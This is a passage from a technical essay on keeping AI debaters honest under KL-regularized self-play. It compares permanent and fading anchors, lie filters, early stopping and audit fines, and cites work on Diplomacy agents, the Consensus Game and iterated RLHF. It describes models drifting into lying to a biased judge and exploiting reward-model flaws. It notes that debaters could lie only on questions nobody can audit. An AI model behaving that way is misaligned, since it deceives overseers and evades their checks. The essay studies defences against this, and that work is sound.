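None of these results shows how honesty changes from one replacement of the reference to the next. MPO comes closest, because its safety scores cover every round. But safety is a poor proxy for honesty, since a refusal and a comforting falsehood can both look harmless.

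Tang and colleagues tested honesty using a separate reward model that rates answers on several qualities, including truthfulness and honesty. The penalized models scored higher on these qualities than the unpenalized ones, which fits the idea that an anchor protects honesty from a weak judge. However, a reward model estimates honesty from the text of an answer and, like a preference model, can overrate a confident falsehood. The reference in those runs also stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show how honesty changes when a developer replaces it.

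AdvGame suggests that training rewards are an unreliable way to detect such changes. Paulus and colleagues tried a judge that scored one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Rewards on held-out prompts appeared to improve for both players, but HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% under the comparing judge. They take this as a sign that single scores are easier to exploit. Both versions penalized moving away from the original model, so the penalty did not prevent the problem.

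Short experiments could miss a loss of honesty even if they tested for it. In the earlier example of two debaters whose judge picks the honest side 45% of the time, three stages with a moving reference reduce honesty only from 99% to 97.9%. On 805 questions, that would mean about 17 dishonest answers instead of 8, which could plausibly happen by chance. A more sensitive test would use fixed pairs of honest and dishonest answers and record the probability the model gives to each. In this example, it would show the log-odds of honesty falling by 0.25 at every replacement, long before the model lied often enough for anyone to notice.

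## Ways to keep an honest anchor while the reference moves

Regularized Nash dynamics can reach an exact equilibrium because the moving reference catches up with the policy and stops pulling on it. An honest starting model loses its pull for the same reason. Developers could restore some of that pull in several ways, and the two-debater game is a simple place to test them. The debaters start out honest 99% of the time, and τ is 0.2. The game favors honesty when the judge picks the honest side 55% of the time, is neutral at 50%, and penalizes honesty at 45%.

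### A permanent share for the starting policy

One option is to build every new reference partly from the honest starting policy μ₀. If π_k is the solution of stage k, the next reference is

μ_{k+1}(a) ∝ μ₀(a)^β · π_k(a)^(1−β)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the reference never moves, and at 0 this is the ordinary moving reference. In log-odds the geometric mixture is a plain average, so a stage gives

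L_{k+1} = β·L₀ + (1−β)·L_k + ΔQ/τ

If the advantage ΔQ is constant, the log-odds settle at

L = L₀ + ΔQ/(τβ)

This is the formula for a fixed reference of strength τβ. The table shows where honesty settles. In the tied case, each stage estimates payoffs from 25 debates per question, as in the earlier drift example, and the figure is an average over questions.

| Weight β on the starting policy | Judge favors honesty (55%) | Tie, noisy estimates | Judge favors lies (45%) |
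|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed reference) | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 97% | 40% |
| 0 (moving reference) | 100% | 81% after 100 stages, still falling | 0% |

Even a small weight β limits the effect of noise well, because each stage now removes a fraction β of the error left by earlier stages. A small weight protects much less against a biased judge. Lying becomes as common as honesty once the judge's bias reaches τβL₀, which is 23 percentage points at β = 0.25 but under 5 at β = 0.05.

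The bias also returns in games with a responsive opponent. The penalty toward the mixture amounts to a penalty of strength τβ toward the starting policy plus one of strength τ(1−β) toward the latest solution, and only the second vanishes when the policy stops moving. In the matching pennies example with the 99.9% starting reference, β = 0.25 leaves an exploitability of about 0.17, the same as a fixed reference at τ = 0.05. The developer gains easier learning, because each stage is as well damped as at the full τ and multiplies the divergence from the final policy by at most 1−β.

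The fixed-magnet method (Sokota et al.), Nash-MD (Munos et al.) and Nash Prox (Tiapkin et al.) already work much like this, and all three converge to the regularized equilibrium.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, derive the same mixture for training against a reward model, with no opponent. Their method, DAR, won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the original model across three tasks, while GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, won 85.2%. They credit a reference that keeps getting closer to the best policy. The τβ equivalence suggests a simpler explanation, that the mixture acts like a weaker penalty. When they varied the penalty's strength, DAR still earned more reward for a given divergence. But for DAR they measured divergence from the mixture, which had moved along with the policy, so the comparison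 is biased in DAR's favor.

Their test without the original model is more informative about keeping an honest anchor. When the original model's weight was zero, answers grew needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked an end marker. So a small permanent weight on the original model limited the effect of at least one reward model error for the length of their runs.

### An anchor that fades

If a permanent share leaves a bias, the natural next step is to let the share shrink to zero. Mathematicians have studied this idea since 1967, when Halpern proposed an iteration for finding a fixed point of a map T:

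x_k = λ_k · u + (1 − λ_k) · T(x_{k−1})

The point u is the anchor and λ_k is its weight at step k. The map can be any that never increases the distance between two points. Rotation about a center is one such map, and applying it repeatedly moves a point in circles, much as plain self-play does. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence analysis of the Halpern iteration with adaptive anchoring parameters*, give conditions for the anchored version to converge. If the weights follow a schedule chosen in advance, they must go to zero and their sum must be infinite. They must also meet a further condition, which a steady decrease satisfies. The limit is then the fixed point nearest to the anchor.

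That last property is attractive here because, if T solves a stage and u is the honest starting policy, the iteration would find the equilibrium closest to u. The classical theorem uses straight-line distance, so it doesn't directly cover KL penalties, but a short argument shows why a fading anchor should find the nearest equilibrium with KL penalties too.

Hold the weight at some β until the policies settle, and call the result π_β. These policies form the regularized equilibrium of strength τβ, so neither player gains, after the penalty, by switching alone to its policy in an equilibrium π* of the original game. Writing this out for both players and adding gives

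D(π_β, μ₀) ≤ D(π*, μ₀) − G/(τβ)

As before, D is the KL divergence summed over the players, and G is their total gain in payoff from the switch. G can't be negative, so the settled policies are never farther from the starting policy than the nearest equilibrium is. As β goes to zero, they approach that nearest equilibrium. Shrinking τ with a fixed reference selects the same equilibrium, by the same inequality.

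The closest-equilibrium theorem for a moving reference assumes an equilibrium that uses every action, but this argument doesn't. It also applies to each player separately. Because equilibrium policies are interchangeable, the debater ends at the equilibrium policy nearest to its own starting policy, however bad the opponent's starting policy was.

The game with a lax opponent, where a moving reference made the debater permanently less honest, shows the difference. The table gives the results of repeating that calculation with a weight of 1/k on the starting policies in the reference for stage k.

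| After stage | Honesty, moving reference alone | Honesty, fading anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 98.0% |
| 40 | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| Limit | 94.3% | 99.0% |

The debater's honesty still dips while the opponent is learning. Once the opponent checks reliably, the anchor brings it back to 99%, and the final pair of policies is an exact equilibrium.

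The weights have to fade slowly for this to happen. If they fall as 1/k², their sum is finite, the pull becomes too weak to undo the early damage, and honesty in this game levels off at about 96.6%. He, Xu and colleagues give a geometric example of the same failure. Their algorithm sets its weights based on its own progress, and in the example the weights have a finite sum and the iteration converges to a point that isn't the nearest solution.

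A fading anchor helps much less when the judge prefers lies. With a weight of 1/k and a constant advantage, K stages have the same effect as a fixed reference of strength 2τ/(K+1). If the judge picks the honest side 45% of the time, the debaters lie more often than not after 36 stages, compared with 19 without the anchor. The anchor roughly doubles the time this takes but doesn't change the policy the debaters converge to.

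As the anchor's weight shrinks, so does the force that corrects sampling errors. In the tied game with 25 debates per question, average honesty after 100 stages is about 91% with a shrinking weight, compared with 81% with a moving reference alone and 97% with a permanent weight of 0.05. For the errors to shrink to zero, the estimates must also become more accurate as the weight shrinks. With weights of 1/k, the number of debates in stage k has to grow faster than k.

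Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, use a fading anchor for a different reason, which is speed. They start from the method of *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* and change one line. Instead of the latest reference σ_k, the penalty pulls toward

(k·σ_k + σ₁)/(k+1)

where σ₁ is the starting strategy. Its weight is 1/(k+1), which goes to zero but has an infinite sum. With exact payoffs, the guaranteed distance from equilibrium after T updates falls roughly as 1/T, compared with 1/√T before the change. With noisy payoffs it falls roughly as 1/T^(1/7), compared with 1/T^(1/10). *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a similar benefit for Halpern's iteration, whose weights of 1/(k+2) give optimal guarantees for the last iterate in problems of the zero-sum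 type.

So keeping some influence from the starting policy and letting it fade needn't slow convergence, and may speed it up. With noise, though, the result for a run of T updates requires stages of at least T^(6/7) updates. A run of ten million updates therefore has at most ten stages, each at least a million updates long. Such long stages average out the noise, which fits the need for better estimates as the anchor fades. Even then, apart from a logarithmic factor, cutting the guaranteed error tenfold takes ten million times as many updates. Abe and colleagues also use squared distance and ordinary averages instead of KL divergence, and they prove convergence to some equilibrium without identifying which.

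### Anchors kept on purpose

In some games, a developer wants to keep the bias toward the reference. One example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players need one another's support to make progress, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. An agent that learns only from copies of itself can develop conventions that no person shares.

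*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method with a KL penalty that anchors it to a policy imitating human players. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1 (λ in the paper), the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy. With a weaker anchor, τ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. In chess and Go, search regularized toward a human model won more than 85% of its games against that model and predicted human moves slightly better than the model did.

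They also proved two bounds. In the long run, the KL divergence of the agent's average policy from the anchor is at most D/τ, where D is the largest possible reward. In two-player zero-sum games, that policy's exploitability is at most proportional to τ. Raising τ therefore tightens the first bound and loosens the second. The first bound is too loose to guarantee honesty. A debater who always lies has a divergence of only 4.6 from a reference that is honest 99% of the time, so if a win is worth one point, the bound excludes that debater only when τ exceeds about 0.22.

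In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, Diplodocus, by self-play with a human-imitation anchor that stayed fixed throughout. Diplodocus models other players as having different values of τ, so some play close to human habit and others nearer to pure calculation. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with τ at only 0.0001, so the anchor affects its play mainly through how it expects others to play.

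Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. An average player scores about 14%.

| Agent | Average score | Elo rank among those with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (stronger anchor in training) | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained against the human-imitation policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

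Each agent played only 50 games, so the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot.

DNVI, an agent that didn't play in the tournament, is the most useful comparison for the question of an honest start, because a good starting point alone didn't preserve what its developers wanted. It began self-play from the human-imitation policy but had no penalty for leaving it, and it drifted away from human play as training went on. Against a mixed group of other programs it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

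Still, Diplomacy is a favorable case for an anchor because playing in a way that people understand helps an agent win, so the anchor and the payoffs mostly favor the same moves. In a debate, an honest anchor and the payoffs favor the same arguments only if the judge can recognize the truth.

In the Consensus Game, a generator produces answers and a discriminator judges them. The payoffs don't favor true answers over false ones, so the fixed anchor determines which answers the two players settle on. Jacob and colleagues tested the game on two small LLaMA models without training them further. On a set of difficult science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.3% when it ranked answers by probability to 58.3% with the game's discriminator.

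Some of that gain came from how the starting policies were prepared. One of them scored 56.5% without the game. On TruthfulQA, the game raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 33.1% to 39.8%, but the discriminator alone scored 39.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the same model scored 61.1% with the game and 69.2% with the discriminator alone. Changing the two players' penalty strengths raised the game's score to 70.6%. The anchor selects an equilibrium that fits the starting policies, so how well it selects depends on the quality of those policies and on how far each player may depart from them.

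### Removing lies from the reference

A developer could try to give every dishonest answer a probability of zero in the starting reference, since an answer that starts at zero stays at zero through every later stage. But language models rarely produce exact zeros, and any lie can be told in many ways.

Suppose a filter removes 99.9% of the lies, measured by their probability under the starting model. A model that lied 1% of the time now lies once in 100,000 answers. If the judge picks the honest side 45% of the time, lies become as common as honest answers after about 46 stages, instead of 18 without the filter. Each further thousandfold reduction in lies adds about 28 more stages, and only a perfect filter prevents this outcome permanently.

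The filter also needs a way to recognize lies. A developer who had a way to recognize lies on the questions that matter could use it to judge the debates. The filter could also permanently remove true answers.

Existing systems that limit the available actions select them by probability. In the Consensus Game, the generator chooses from a short list, which for open-ended questions is sampled from the language model with unlikely words excluded. This removes gibberish but keeps popular falsehoods. If the current policy supplies the samples, a lie that was once too rare to make the list can appear once training has made it more common. Drawing every sample from the original model prevents this but limits the trained model to answers the original would have given.

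Diplomacy provides some evidence that a short list is a poor substitute for a penalty. An earlier agent searched over up to 30 moves that a human-imitation model considered likely, with no penalty on its choice among them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues found that this search made the agent much less accurate at predicting people's moves. Every move on the list was plausible for a human, but the agent didn't choose among them as a human would.

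### Stopping early or going part of the way back

The easiest protection is to stop moving the reference after a few stages, which works surprisingly well in the two examples used so far. Four stages of matching pennies at τ = 0.2 bring exploitability down to 0.005, and four stages of the two-debater game with a judge at 45% lower honesty only from 99% to 97%. Giving the honest starting reference a permanent share of 0.25 preserves the same amount of honesty but leaves exploitability at 0.17.

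Stopping after a few stages works better here because the policy approaches equilibrium faster than the judge's bias builds up. Where the players respond to each other, each stage removes most of the remaining distance to equilibrium, while a steady bias in the judge adds the same small error each time. A few stages can therefore bring that part of the game close to equilibrium before the bias does much harm.

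I would not count on such a clean separation in a real debate, where the number of stages needed is unknown.

The developer also needs a way to tell when to stop. Win rates don't show the decline in honesty, and questions with known answers show it only for similar questions.

The developer can also train for as long as seems useful and then move the policy part of the way back toward the starting model, for example halfway, by averaging the log-odds of the final and starting policies. After 40 stages with a judge at 45%, honesty has fallen to 0.4%, and going halfway back raises it to 40%. But in matching pennies, going halfway back from an even split toward the 99.9% start produces a policy that shows heads 97% of the time, with an exploitability of 0.94. The step back undoes good changes along with bad ones, and the opponent gets no chance to adjust. An anchor inside the training loop avoids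 this problem because the players keep responding to each other while the anchor is in effect.

In practice, developers average the models' parameters instead of their log-odds. *Rewarded soups* (2023) reports that this works even though networks are far from linear, provided the models come from the same pretrained starting point. Its experiments combine models trained on different rewards. They give a reason to expect that averaging the current model with the honest starting model will produce a usable model, but not that its honesty will be halfway between theirs.

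In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested a partial return over several rounds of preference training. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and trained the policy against it. The policy had 410 million parameters, and they used a much larger reward model in place of human raters. They compared starting each round from the original model, from the latest model, and from a point between the previous round's starting and final models.

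Starting again from the original was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. The other two methods often failed to recover when the policy had exploited the reward model's flaws in an early round. The partial return anchors the policy to the original less with each round. If each round begins halfway between the previous round's starting and final models, the original's direct share falls to an eighth by the start of the fourth round. The penalty's reference moved too, since the penalty measured divergence from each round's starting model. But its nominal weight was only 0.0001, so the starting points probably affected the results more than the penalty did.

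### Making honesty win

If training converges exactly to an equilibrium, the anchor can only affect which equilibrium it reaches. When the judge picks the honest side 45% of the time, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to lie, so every method that converges to an equilibrium ends there, however honest its anchor. A permanent penalty for moving away from an honest anchor can limit the lying, but only by keeping the debaters away from the equilibrium. The remaining option is to change the game so that lying is no longer the only equilibrium.

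The direct way to keep the anchor honest is to improve the judge. Wolf and colleagues found that the reward model became more reliable from round to round, and that training it on the pooled preferences from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. Their simulated raters were right by definition, but in an oversight game, retraining the judge corrects only errors that somebody can detect.

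A developer who can check a few debates thoroughly may be able to change the payoffs instead. Suppose a win is worth one point, an audit settles the truth in one debate out of every hundred, and a debater caught lying forfeits six points to its opponent. This penalty lowers the average payoff of lying by 0.06. If the judge picks an honest debater over a liar 45% of the time, honesty's disadvantage of 0.05 becomes an advantage of 0.01, and the only equilibrium is for both debaters to be honest. Giving the points to the opponent keeps the total payoff constant, as the convergence proofs require.

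With a moving reference, even this small advantage is eventually enough, because it adds 0.05 to the log-odds of honesty at every stage. A repair should still come early. If the developer introduces the fine after 40 stages of decline, the debaters need another 200 stages to get back to 99% honesty. With a fixed reference, they would return to 99% as soon as they settled under the new rules.

Ties are easier to repair. Suppose that, in the game with a lax opponent, the debater loses 0.05 points to the opponent for each lie the opponent checks. Once the opponent checks every answer, the log-odds of honesty rise by 0.25 per stage and recover from the early loss in about seven stages. The probability of honesty then keeps rising toward 100%, whereas with the fading anchor it would have stopped at 99%.

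Fines work only where an audit can establish the truth, and oversight games exist largely for questions where that is hard. Auditing a random sample of debates helps if the sample includes every kind of question on which the judge favors the wrong side. If nobody can audit one kind of question, debaters who learn to recognize it can lie there and be honest everywhere else. On questions that nobody can audit, a fading anchor preserves honesty if the judge is indifferent, and a permanent anchor slows or limits the damage if the judge favors the wrong side.
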